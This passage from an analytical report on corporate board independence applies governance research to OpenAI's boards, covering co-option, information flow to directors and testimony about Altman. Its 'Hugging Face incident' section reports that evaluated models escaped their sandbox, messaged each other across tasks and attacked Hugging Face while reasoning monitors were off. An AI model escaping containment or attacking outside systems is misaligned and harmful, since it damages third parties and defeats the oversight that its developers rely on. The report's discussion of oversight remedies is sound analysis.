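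Researchers can also learn least from the reform about companies structured like OpenAI, because the exchanges exempted companies in which one person, group or firm holds more than half the votes. If OpenAI Group listed its shares under its present structure, it would probably qualify for this exemption, because the Foundation alone appoints its directors. Its agreement with California's attorney general would still require a majority of independent directors.

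### Whether the dismissals help

*The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998), the first large study of its kind, did not find that companies with more independent boards performed better, as might be expected if independent directors remove failing chief executives more readily. Less profitable companies tended to make their boards more independent, but their profits did not then improve. Hermalin and Weisbach reached much the same conclusion in a survey of the wider research. They found that a board's composition was correlated with its decisions about replacing the chief executive, but not with the company's performance.

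These findings can be reconciled. If an independent board raises the yearly chance of a needed dismissal by 2.4 percentage points, and each such dismissal adds 10 per cent to the company's value, the average gain is 0.24 per cent a year. Half of the companies in Guo and Masulis's sample had yearly returns between 20 per cent below the market and 23 per cent above it, so a gain of that size would be nearly impossible to detect. Reverse causation could also hide it.

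Averages may also hide differences between directors. In *Powerful Independent Directors*, Kathy Fogel, Liping Ma and Randall Morck measured how well connected directors were through their other posts and acquaintances. Companies with well-connected independent directors were worth more, and their share prices fell when such a director died suddenly. Sudden deaths are useful evidence because companies don't choose their timing. The fall could reflect the loss of a good monitor, or equally the loss of someone who brought in business or gave good advice.

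Directors may also dismiss the wrong chief executives. Chen and colleagues studied 2,590 listed American companies between 1997 and 2019. More than half of the independent directors also sat on other listed companies' boards. For each director, the researchers ranked the companies on whose boards the director sat by their share returns that year. They then calculated the fraction of each company's independent directors for whom it was the worst performer.

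A typical (one standard deviation) increase in that fraction raised the yearly chance of a forced turnover by 0.79 to 0.94 percentage points, or roughly a third of the average rate. These estimates allow for the company's own results and its industry's. A chief executive could therefore lose the job partly because the directors' other companies were doing well.

The pattern seems to come from directors comparing the companies they serve, rather than from similar business conditions at those companies. The effect faded after a director left the board, even though the two companies' businesses remained as similar as before. It also disappeared when the researchers substituted the directors of a similar company. After the 2008 financial crisis, companies whose directors also sat on banks' boards dismissed fewer chief executives, presumably because those companies looked good compared with the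 banks.

These dismissals seem to have been mistakes, at least on average, so independence from management evidently does not stop directors from judging performance by a poor measure. When a company was the worst performer that at least half of its independent directors served, profits after a dismissal were weaker than at similar companies that kept their chief executive. Share prices fell by 3.4 per cent around the announcement of such dismissals, compared with 1.0 per cent where the company was the worst performer for few of its directors. The effect was strongest where performance was hard to judge and directors sat on many boards.

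### Boards without owners

None of these companies was a charity. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen expected managers to have even fewer votes on a charity's board, or no seats at all, because a charity has no owners. It has no shareholders who could replace a board that protects bad managers, or sell to a buyer who would. Donors would therefore have little assurance that their money was safe if managers and their chosen friends controlled the board.

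Later evidence supports their view that buyers discipline charities less. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) compares nonprofit and for-profit hospitals in America, which do the same work. Hospital groups acquired 4.8 per cent of the for-profit hospitals each year, and the rate for comparable nonprofits was about 2 percentage points lower. Nonprofits with poor finances were half as likely to be acquired as for-profits with equally poor finances. Poor care did not affect a nonprofit's chances of being acquired.

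Large charities only partly follow the advice about insiders. Lewellen and colleagues compared the boards of 21 large nonprofit hospital groups with those of 14 publicly traded ones between 2009 and 2018, and separately looked up directors' careers in 2019.

| Boards of hospital groups | Nonprofit | Listed for-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of directors | 19.8 | 9.0 |
| Share who are not independent | 21% | 19% |
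| Average number of employees who are not executives | 1.19 | 0 |
| Average number of non-employees with a conflict of interest | 1.69 | 0.52 |
| Directors without ties to the group who have worked in healthcare | 39% | 61% |
| Typical pay of an outside director | None | $270,000 a year |

About four-fifths of the directors are independent in both columns, but the nonprofits' boards are twice as large, and their members are usually unpaid and less often know the industry. The paper argues that this makes them weaker monitors. It also acknowledges a more generous explanation, that charities need large boards to raise money and represent the people they serve.

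In 2014, 46 per cent of nonprofit hospitals had at least one trustee who did business with the hospital, directly or through a relative, compared with 7 per cent of all nonprofits, according to Nonprofit Quarterly (2016). Outside directors with commercial links, like those at OpenAI, are therefore normal at a large charity that runs a business. Such links may still be harmful, but OpenAI is less unusual than its critics sometimes imply. In other respects the Foundation's board looks more like a listed company's, with eleven members and only one executive.

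Researchers have found some evidence that insiders on nonprofit boards serve their own interests. In *Board composition and nonprofit conduct*, Brickley, Van Horn and Wedig (2010) studied 308 nonprofit hospitals between 1998 and 2002. They estimated what each chief executive would earn in an ordinary labour market and treated anything above that as excess pay. Excess pay was higher where the chief executive and other employees sat on the board. The difference was fairly small, but larger where the hospital had little competition. A powerful chief executive might obtain both a high salary and a friendly board, so they ran further tests for reverse causation and concluded that it did not explain the result.

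*Non-Profit Hospital Governance, Conduct, and CEO Pay*, a later study, found a similar link with pay and a strong link with hospital finances. Nonprofit hospitals whose chief executive sat on the board charged private insurers higher prices and had higher profit margins. Their quality of care was slightly better, but they served somewhat fewer low-income patients. These are correlations, and boards may be more likely to give a seat to chief executives who bring in more money. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if executives' votes moved a charity towards commercial goals.

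Outside enforcement can make up for some weaknesses on the board. Desai and Yetman compared American states and found that charities spent more on their charitable purposes where the law did more to stop insiders from taking the surplus, and that insiders earned less where reporting rules were stricter. States with stricter laws may differ in other ways, so the laws may not be the only cause. The study also measured spending and pay, which outsiders can check in a charity's accounts. A regulator would find it much harder to notice a chief executive who neglected the mission while keeping accurate accounts.

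### What hospital boards dismiss for

Nonprofit hospitals offer a fairly direct test of whether a charity's board will act on its mission. In *Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2025) define a "nonprofit enterprise" as a nonprofit or similar body that earns most of its money by running a business, and give Anthropic as an example of the modern form. Nonprofit hospitals fit this definition well, since donations bring in only about 1 per cent of their revenue. They also have highly paid managers and for-profit competitors. Researchers can partly measure how well they fulfil their mission, because the federal government publishes data on death rates, readmissions and patient satisfaction.

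Lewellen and colleagues followed the chief executives of 2,003 nonprofit hospitals from 2000 to 2018, counting all departures rather than trying to identify dismissals. Each year, 10.8 per cent of chief executives left in the fifth of hospitals with the highest profit margins, compared with 15.4 per cent in the fifth with the lowest. These boards took financial results into account, though they were less responsive to performance than for-profit boards.

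They paid much less attention to the mission. Chief executives were no more likely to leave when a hospital spent little on charity care or treated few patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. High death rates and frequent repeat admissions made no clear difference either. But chief executives were about two percentage points more likely to leave when the share of patients who would not recommend the hospital rose by one standard deviation. Chief executives' pay also generally rose with profits but not with the quality of care.

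Hospital directors may care about deaths despite these results. Death rates are noisy, and a chief executive may have little influence over them in any one year, so a sensible board might give them limited weight. Some boards may have pressed for better care without replacing anyone. According to the paper, boards also have a good reason to react to losses, since a hospital that runs out of money cannot treat anybody. But directors appear to have replaced chief executives mainly over money, even though they had no financial stake and had official measures of the quality of care.

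That is discouraging for AI companies, whose boards have a harder task. A hospital's failures show up within weeks or months in statistics adjusted for how ill the patients were. The harm that OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors most need to prevent may not have happened yet, and experts disagree about how likely it is.

### A chief executive who is succeeding

Nearly all of this research concerns chief executives who were doing badly by ordinary commercial standards, but a board with a public mission may have to dismiss one who is doing well. When OpenAI's directors removed Altman, the company's value had roughly tripled within the year.

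Guo and Masulis's results give little reason to expect independent directors to act in that situation. When they divided companies into five groups by performance, the new rules raised dismissals significantly only in the worst group, whose shares had trailed the market by an average of 45 per cent over the year. In the next group, which trailed by 17 per cent, greater board independence made no significant difference.

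The theory behind their study explains this by assuming that directors begin with a rough estimate of a chief executive's ability and revise it as results come in. They can also investigate for themselves, which independent directors are more willing to do. Any board will dismiss a chief executive after disastrous results, and no board will after excellent ones, since directors are unlikely to discover anything bad enough to outweigh them. Independence matters when results fall between these extremes and raise doubts that an investigation can settle.

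Judging a chief executive by profit is reasonable at a listed company, where profit is both the goal and the main evidence of progress. At a company with a safety mission, revenue is evidence that the chief executive can sell the product, but it is weak evidence of whether the product is safe. Rapid growth might even be a warning sign. To dismiss the chief executive over safety, the directors would have to act on what they had found out privately while staff, investors and the press saw a success.

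Guo and Masulis excluded dismissals that poor performance could not explain, though these are among the most relevant cases for a mission-bound board. In one such case, Hewlett-Packard removed its chief executive, Mark Hurd, in 2010 for violating its standards of conduct. The company's shares had beaten the market by 101 per cent during his five years in charge.

The authors also noted that, after the reforms, dismissals for breaking the law or company rules were more common at companies that had been forced to add independent directors than at those that already complied. This is the best available evidence, though weak, that independent directors will remove a chief executive for reasons other than money. The authors did not estimate the size of the effect, and regulators were pressing many companies to investigate their accounts at the time. OpenAI's case also differs because its directors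 could cite only a loss of trust, which is harder to demonstrate to outsiders than a broken rule.

Success may also gradually weaken the board. Graham and colleagues found that board independence declines faster under chief executives who perform well, so the directors best placed to object may have left by the time an objection is needed. Chen and colleagues found that directors were less likely to miss many meetings of the worst-performing company they served. If a director also oversees a bank or a software firm, OpenAI or Anthropic will seldom be the one in commercial trouble, so the director might give it less attention.

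The finding about hospital patients is more hopeful, because boards did seem to act on patient satisfaction, which is part of a hospital's mission rather than its finances. One plausible reason is that an outside agency runs the survey and asks every hospital's patients the same questions, so a chief executive cannot easily dismiss a bad score as one director's opinion. An AI company's board could try something similar by agreeing in advance on measures of safety that outsiders would check, and on what results would put the chief executive's job at risk. If directors later had to remove a popular chief executive, they could then point staff to a published failure.

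## What outside directors can find out

Outside directors are freer than insiders to dismiss a chief executive, but they may be less able to tell whether they should. They usually have full-time jobs elsewhere, and management prepares most of what they read. Insiders know far more, but their careers depend on the chief executive. Published safety measures would make outside directors less dependent on the chief executive for information.

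Delaware law lets a director inspect the corporation's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, but this right is of little use to a director who does not know there is anything to look for.

### Why a chief executive might keep quiet

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) analyses a board that both advises a chief executive and monitors them, meaning that it tries to impose its own choice of project. Chief executives value advice but dislike losing control. The information they give directors improves the advice, but also makes the directors more likely to overrule them.

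Adams and Ferreira (2005), a working-paper version with the same title, set out the model in four steps.

1. Shareholders choose a board with a degree of independence *I*, between 0 and 1. The more independent the directors are, the less it costs them to overrule the chief executive.
2. The chief executive learns which set of projects is worth considering and decides whether to tell the board. Sometimes the directors find out anyway.
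3. The directors investigate. If they know which projects matter, they learn which one is best for shareholders. If not, they learn nothing useful. They also decide how hard to try to take control.
4. If they succeed, they choose the project. If they fail, the chief executive chooses, after hearing their advice.

The chief executive's favourite project differs from the shareholders' by an amount *g*, and keeping control is worth *b* to the chief executive. Because the two sides want different things, the directors keep their advice somewhat vague, which leaves the chief executive with some uncertainty, *v*, about the best project. Without useful advice, *v* would be 1/12.

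Directors try harder to take control when they know enough to use it well. An informed board succeeds with probability *I*(*v* + *g*²) and an uninformed one with probability *Ig*². Telling the board therefore raises the chance of losing control by *Iv*. The chief executive will do it only if the advice is worth at least as much as the expected loss:

1/12 − *v* ≥ *Iv*(*b* − *v*)

If the chief executive cares enough about control, the expected loss from sharing information grows with the board's independence, while the value of the board's advice stays the same. Suppose the chief executive values good advice at 10 and control at 100. If sharing information with a fully independent board raises the chance of losing control by 20 percentage points, the expected loss is 20, so the chief executive keeps quiet. With a board half as independent, the chance rises by 10 points and the expected loss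 is 10, which is just low enough for the chief executive to share the information.

The friendlier board may even overrule the chief executive more often, because it knows more. If *g* is 0.05, *v* is about 0.016, and an informed board with an independence of 0.5 takes control 3.7 times as often as an uninformed board with an independence of 1.

However, shareholders do not always want a friendly board. A chief executive who cares little about control will be open even with a fully independent board. One who cares enormously about control would confide only in a very tame board. Shareholders may then prefer independent directors who hear nothing from the chief executive, but only if those directors have a reasonable chance of learning the facts some other way. How much a board loses by being independent therefore depends partly on its other sources of information.

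The model leaves out some things that matter at OpenAI. In the model, the chief executive can withhold information but cannot give false information. The board does not punish silence because, as Adams and Ferreira explain, directors with little time may not know what information they need. OpenAI's directors eventually dismissed Sam Altman for what they saw as a lack of candour. In the basic model, friendly directors also still want what shareholders want. At a company with a public mission, directors who are close enough to the chief executive to hear everything may have come to share the chief executive's view of the mission.

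Adams and Ferreira found that the conflict between advising and monitoring disappears if separate boards do the two jobs, as in some European countries. The chief executive can then be open with the advisers without helping the monitors. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee can do some of the monitoring. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could do something similar, but separating the roles helps less when the same people do both jobs.

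### What happened when companies added outsiders

In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) tested whether outside directors do worse where information about the company is hard to get. They used the same wave of American reforms as Guo and Masulis, relying mainly on the rule that audit committees must consist only of independent directors. They compared how performance changed between 2000, before the reforms, and 2005 at companies whose boards already met the new requirements in 2000 and at companies whose boards did not.

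*The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011) describes a study that estimated how hard it is for outside directors to get information about a company. The study looked at how many stock analysts forecast the company's earnings, how much the analysts disagreed and how wrong they were. Tung reports the results for a 10 per cent increase in the share of independent directors.

| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies with the cheapest information | Quarter with the costliest information |
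|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Market value relative to the cost of replacing the assets (Tobin's Q) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual share return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

Across all companies, adding independent directors had no significant effect. If adding them helps some companies and harms others, these opposite effects may partly explain why Bhagat and Black found no general link between independence and performance.

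The direction of these effects is easier to believe than their size. On a board of ten, 10 per cent is one seat, and it would be surprising if changing one seat lowered a company's market value by nearly a sixth. Tung also points out that managers influence how much analysts know, and that directors can see far more than analysts. A company that is opaque to analysts might therefore be fairly transparent to its board.

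For decisions about safety, an AI developer seems closer to the companies that outsiders find hard to learn about. A director with a safety mission needs to know what an unreleased model can do, what went wrong in testing and whether anyone skipped a review. Little of this reaches outsiders before a release, and few directors could interpret the raw results. Measured by the number of analysts who follow it, Anthropic may soon look easy to learn about, because it is now listed and will presumably attract many of them, but analysts mostly forecast earnings.

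It is better to make information easier for outside directors to get than to let insiders run the board. Duchin and colleagues measured financial performance, and directors of a company with a public mission may sometimes have to accept lower profits. But poorly informed directors can also make mistakes about safety, by delaying a harmless model or approving a dangerous one.

### What OpenAI's directors did not hear

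Helen Toner, an outside director when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, testified that the board learned of the launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She found out from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Shivon Zilis, another outside director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times). Zilis's evidence alone would carry less weight because she works for Elon Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner has no such tie.

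Three of the nine directors in 2022 worked for OpenAI and almost certainly knew about the launch, so the witnesses must have meant the outside directors when they spoke of "the board". In OpenAI's defence, the company presented ChatGPT as a research preview, few people expected it to become so popular, and chief executives do not normally ask the board about every product. But the outside directors were responsible for a safety mission, and they could not judge whether a release was minor if nobody told them about it.

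The directors also worried that Altman was not disclosing potential conflicts of interest, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. For example, Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI has described his ownership as a temporary arrangement that gave him no financial interest in the fund.

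Mira Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her, when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its internal safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she said no. Altman said this to an executive, not to the board, but Murati worked at the company every day and could ask the lawyers herself. An outside director who was told the same thing would have been much less likely to discover that it was wrong.

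Tasha McCauley told the court that the nonprofit's mandate was to oversee the business beneath it, and that "our primary way to do that was being called into question". She had joined the board in 2018 believing that its structure could resist pressure from investors, Piedmont Exedra reports. The structure could do so only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed.

David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, said that a nonprofit's board could not accept a chief executive who failed to give it complete and reliable information. He was describing normal practice, based on facts that Musk's lawyer asked him to assume, so his testimony does not show what Altman did. Musk's side paid him at least $300,000.

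Altman rejected the witnesses' accounts. A lawyer for Musk listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley and asked Altman whether he agreed that he had misled people. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman replied that he did not know what they had said but did not agree. He told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). OpenAI's account relies largely on the 2024 investigation. The investigation's published summary attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety.

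The outside directors learned much of what they knew in 2023 from two insiders. Robertson and Lopatto report that Toner testified the process began when Ilya Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever later secretly sent the outside directors a 52-page memo that relied mainly on Murati's screenshots.

Information from insiders is hard to check. The directors could not ask many people about the memo without alerting Altman, and they had no staff to examine it. The two insiders also may not have wanted what the directors decided to do. Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

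### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's new structure faced a test in July 2026, when the company disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together what the company knew and when.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| May | A team noticed that models on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance |
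| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a test, but advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 7 July | The company resumed testing after fixing a server that the models had crashed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, before OpenAI had realised that its own models were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible |

OpenAI discovered about a week after the attack that its own models had carried it out. The company later acknowledged that its systems for monitoring the models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

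It is not publicly known when the Safety and Security Committee first heard about the incident, or whether anyone told it about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation. In August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety, published a brief independent investigation of the models' behaviour.

In this incident, unlike the ChatGPT launch, there is no sign that Altman knew the full story and kept it from the directors. For some weeks, nobody at the company seems to have understood it. Adams and Ferreira's model assumes that the chief executive always has the information, so it does not cover this case. A friendlier board would have heard sooner only if someone had recognised what was worth reporting.

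The timing of the committee's reviews may also matter. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that it had often asked for more data before its final review of a model. That suggests it can get answers when the company wants to release something. In this case the harm came during testing, before any release.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it has announced work on grants and general operations. It had no chief executive when Not For Private Gain published its review in September. Bret Taylor testified that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The committee may still have help that outsiders cannot see, such as consultants or staff lent by the Group.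 Without help, its members, who are part-time directors, would struggle to follow months of internal testing.

Under its agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had not published the first one when Not For Private Gain completed its review, but the anniversary of the restructuring was still several weeks away. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include in the report how it had informed the committee of safety incidents, what the committee had done in response, and how much money and how many people the committee had.

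### Insiders and experts on the board

One way to keep outside directors informed is to give board seats to insiders other than the chief executive. Sutskever's seat helped the outside directors in 2023, because he worked inside the company and could speak to them as a colleague. Altman is now the only executive on either of OpenAI's boards, so the outside directors no longer have such a colleague. A board whose only insider is the chief executive hears from management mainly through that one person, although boards with few insiders are usually thought to be better monitors.

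Insiders on the board also vote, and most of them depend on the chief executive for their jobs. In 2023, three insiders voting together could have blocked Altman's removal. This is less of a problem at OpenAI Group if its reported two-thirds rule, which counts only nonemployee directors, replaces the ordinary majority. The head of safety research, for example, could then join the board without giving Altman another vote on his own removal. Alternatively, that person could attend as a nonvoting observer. Either way, an insider whom Altman could dismiss might not say much in front of him.

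Directors may also not know what to ask, and technical experts can help with that. Kolter is a professor of machine learning, and Paul Christiano has worked on AI alignment for years. In terms of Adams and Ferreira's model, experts may also encourage a chief executive to be more open, because their advice is worth more. Duchin and colleagues found that directors' expertise had no significant effect on companies' performance, but according to Tung they measured financial expertise, academic posts and jobs at other companies. None of these is close to knowing how to test an AI model. An expert who reads only what management sends can still miss a problem that management has missed.

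### Staff, counsel and reporting lines

Staff who work for the board can look for such problems between meetings, and cost is not a good reason to leave the committee without them. If the Foundation spent $20 million a year on 20 investigators and lawyers, that would be about 0.01 per cent of its stake in OpenAI Group, which Not For Private Gain puts at close to $200 billion, and 2 per cent of the $1 billion that the Foundation planned to give away in the year from March 2026.

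The committee would do better to hire its own staff and use OpenAI Group's employees for access and technical support. The agreement with California's attorney general already requires the Group to provide the Foundation with personnel and resources at no charge, under a contract that OpenAI has not published. Staff on loan from the Group would know its systems well, but they might expect to return to jobs under the managers they had been checking.

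Outside directors can also find out more if they have their own lawyers. Murati's account of the skipped safety review depended on what OpenAI's legal department had supposedly said. A director's own lawyer could have checked this without going through Altman. Separate counsel could also have checked the claims in Sutskever's memo in 2023, since a law firm can interview witnesses in confidence and knows which ones need a second source. The inquiry might still have been hard to keep secret for long.

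Direct reporting lines would let the committee get information without anyone having to send disappearing emails. The head of safety could report to the committee as well as to the chief executive, and meet it regularly without other managers present. The committee would probably need a say in that person's pay and dismissal. It would also need to protect the teams that supply the information, because a reporting line is of little use if management can abolish them. According to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving its AGI Readiness team, where she worked.

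The duty to report should not depend on whether staff think an event is serious. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and misjudged them. If they had been required to tell the committee within a day or two of any sign that a model had got around its restrictions, the directors would have known by the end of June, more than two weeks before Hugging Face went public. The directors might have misjudged the signs too, and a rule this broad would produce many false alarms. That is another reason to give the committee its own technical staff, who could sort through the reports and follow up on those the company had dismissed.

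## Who chooses the directors

Better information helps little if directors are reluctant to use it against the person who brought them onto the board. The usual tests of independence cover jobs, payments and business deals, but not how a director got the seat. Suppose a chief executive proposes a retired banker he admires for a vacancy, and the board elects her. She has never worked for the company or sold it anything, so she passes every formal test. But she may feel grateful to him, share his outlook (which could be why he thought of her), and expect him to have a say in whether she stays.

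Shareholders of listed companies vote on directors, but they almost always accept the candidates put to them, and the chief executive has usually approved the list. On a charity's self-perpetuating board, the directors choose new directors without an outside vote, and the chief executive may be one of them.

### Bargaining over vacancies

*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) examines how a board that the chief executive helps to choose can still monitor him. In the paper's model, the sitting directors and the chief executive negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who will fill each vacancy. His bargaining power depends on how much better the directors think he is than any replacement they could hire, and they revise that estimate as results come in.

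Suppose the directors expect a new chief executive to earn the company $100 million a year, the same as any competent replacement. If he demands a friendly director, they can refuse, because they lose nothing if he quits. After four good years, they expect $130 million a year from him. Losing him would now cost $30 million a year, while a friendly director might cost $10 million a year in weaker oversight, so they are better off agreeing. The friendly director then takes part in the next negotiation, which makes the next concession easier to get. Bad results reverse the process, because the directors can insist on an independent newcomer or find a new chief executive.

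The directors in this example are acting sensibly. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that a board has less reason to watch a chief executive closely once he has proved his ability. That reasoning is weaker at a company with a public mission, where growing revenue gives the chief executive more influence over the board without showing that he can be trusted with safety.

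Graham and colleagues found the decline in independence that the model predicts, but it was small and much weaker than the tendency of boards to stay as they were. They also found that share prices rose when powerful chief executives died in office, which suggests that some had kept their jobs longer than shareholders wanted.

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 was an extreme case of this bargaining. Replacing Sam Altman at first meant searching for a new chief executive, but within a weekend it could mean losing nearly all the staff. The two sides then negotiated his return and the board's membership together.

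### Counting co-opted directors

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, proposed a simple measure of a chief executive's influence over the board:

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

The measure runs from 0 to 1. A director counts towards it if the chief executive was in a position to influence the appointment, even without evidence that the director is loyal. Coles and colleagues calculated an average of 0.47 for companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, from 1996 to 2010. Independent directors held 69 per cent of seats on average, but only about half of them had been on the board before the chief executive took over.

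They then tested how strongly a chief executive's departure depended on the company's share returns. They expressed this as an elasticity, the percentage by which the chance of a forced departure rises when returns worsen by 1 per cent.

| Board | Share of co-opted directors | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 1.33 |
| One standard deviation above average | 79% | 0.48 |
| Fully co-opted | 100% | 0.09 |

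The link was almost two-thirds weaker on the second board than on the first, and nearly absent on the third. The ordinary measure of independence made no significant difference. Formally independent directors who joined after the chief executive took office behaved much like insiders, while independent directors who joined earlier were associated with a stronger link. Companies whose boards were more co-opted also paid their chief executives more, without tying the pay more closely to results, and spent more on buildings and equipment.

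Co-option rises the longer a chief executive stays, so the result might only reflect long tenure. The result held when the researchers removed the part of co-option that tenure explains. It was also broadly the same when they used the stock exchanges' reforms of the early 2000s, which made many companies add independent directors while the same chief executive was in charge.

This is hard to fully reconcile with Guo and Masulis, who found that the same reforms made dismissals depend *more* on performance. Both findings could be right if replacing an insider with a co-opted outsider improves oversight, but less than replacing the insider with an outsider chosen without the chief executive's help.

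The results also call for caution because Coles and colleagues counted any departure before the age of 60 as forced, even if the person left for a better job. Their main test also left out companies that had no such departure. At average performance, chief executives with more co-opted boards left more often, perhaps because co-option increases during a chief executive's tenure and is highest at the end. The evidence that co-opted boards react less to bad results is therefore stronger than any evidence that they never dismiss a chief executive.

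### OpenAI's directors since November 2023

Sam Altman has been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019, except for five days in 2023 after the board dismissed him. Just before the dismissal, only one of the six directors, Helen Toner, had joined after he took the job. Co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, was therefore 17 per cent, well below the average for listed companies. It has been far above that average since the dismissal.

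The table tracks the board of the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation. It includes Altman as a member but not as co-opted, because he could not have appointed himself. The last column restarts the count from his return.

| Date | Joined | Left | Co-opted, counting from 2019 | Co-opted, counting from his return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bret Taylor, Larry Summers | Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley | 2 of 3 (67%) | 0 of 3 |
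| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Altman | None | 5 of 7 (71%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| By August 2024 | Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter | None | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| By December 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi | Simo, Summers | 6 of 8 (75%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| July 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince | None | 8 of 10 (80%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | None | 9 of 11 (82%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |

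The three outsiders who joined in March 2024 were Desmond-Hellmann, who had led the Gates Foundation; Seligman, who had been Sony's general counsel; and Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Summers resigned in November 2025 after the release of emails he had exchanged with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, so his exit is not evidence that Altman was pushing out critics.

It makes more sense to count Altman's tenure from 2019 than to restart the count after his absence. Coles and colleagues treat directors who were in place before a chief executive as better monitors because he had no hand in choosing them. That reason does not apply to Taylor and Summers, because Altman took part in the negotiations that put them on the board. A strict reading of the dates would still place them among the earlier directors, since they arrived as part of the settlement that reinstated him.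 They also hired the law firm that investigated him, and the board endorsed the decision to rehire him only after hearing the firm's findings.

The choice now affects only one director, Taylor, though he chairs both boards. Adam D'Angelo, who joined the board in 2018, is the only outside director who served on it before Altman became chief executive.

Seven of the nine directors on the board of OpenAI Group, which would decide whether to dismiss Altman, are co-opted. Under the reported two-thirds rule, dismissing him would require the votes of at least five co-opted directors, even if D'Angelo also voted for it. His dismissal in 2023 took four directors' votes, only one of them from a co-opted director, Toner.

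Toner's vote also shows that the measure, which describes the average behaviour of many boards, can't predict how a particular director will vote. She joined the board under Altman and became one of his firmest opponents.

### Did Altman pick the board?

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe OpenAI's directors as "self-appointed mission guardians" who can put the mission ahead of investors' money and whom investors cannot replace. They think such directors may go too far in pursuing the mission, harming investors and setting back their own cause, as well as give in to commercial pressure, which is critics' usual worry. They cite Altman's dismissal, which nearly destroyed the company and ended with Altman back in charge and several safety-minded leaders gone.

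*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), an article based partly on an interview with Fried, states that Altman selected the current board. That statement follows a quotation from Fried but is not itself a quotation. The paper suggests only that the new directors were "presumably chosen, at least in part," because others expected them to behave differently from the old ones.

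The best evidence for the claim is a set of text messages made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit. During the crisis, Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed possible directors, and Microsoft objected to some of them. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that Altman then proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. OpenAI announced that board. Fortune (2023) had already reported on the Sunday that Taylor was due to join a new board and that executives wanted the existing directors to resign.

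But Altman could not appoint anyone. The outgoing directors had to approve the new board, and they kept D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman and reportedly played a major part in the talks (Goswami and Capoot, *Sam Altman's back*). Microsoft wanted a larger and more experienced board. Although Altman got the three directors he had proposed, the new board looks more like a compromise among several parties than one person's selection.

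Eight of the current eleven directors joined later, and there is much less evidence about how the board found them. Altman was not yet a director when the board elected Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo, but a chief executive does not need a vote to recommend someone, so he could still have recommended them. OpenAI described their careers but not who had suggested them or who else the board had considered, and OpenAI (2024) omits the same information about Kolter. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Gioino's, that Altman proposed the three people who elected the next directors. How much he influenced later appointments is unknown.

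Christiano's appointment is the best evidence that Altman has not filled the board with loyalists. Christiano was an open critic of how the industry, including OpenAI, handles safety when he joined. A chief executive with complete control over appointments could have chosen someone less critical. The OpenAI Foundation seemed to welcome his criticism, calling him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate".

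But a single critic on the board poses little risk to a chief executive. Christiano has one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board and is only a non-voting observer on the Group's board, so he cannot vote there on whether to dismiss Altman. His appointment may also have helped OpenAI's reputation two months after the Hugging Face incident. A better test of the board's independence will be whether it adds more people like him and whether he is still there after a serious disagreement.

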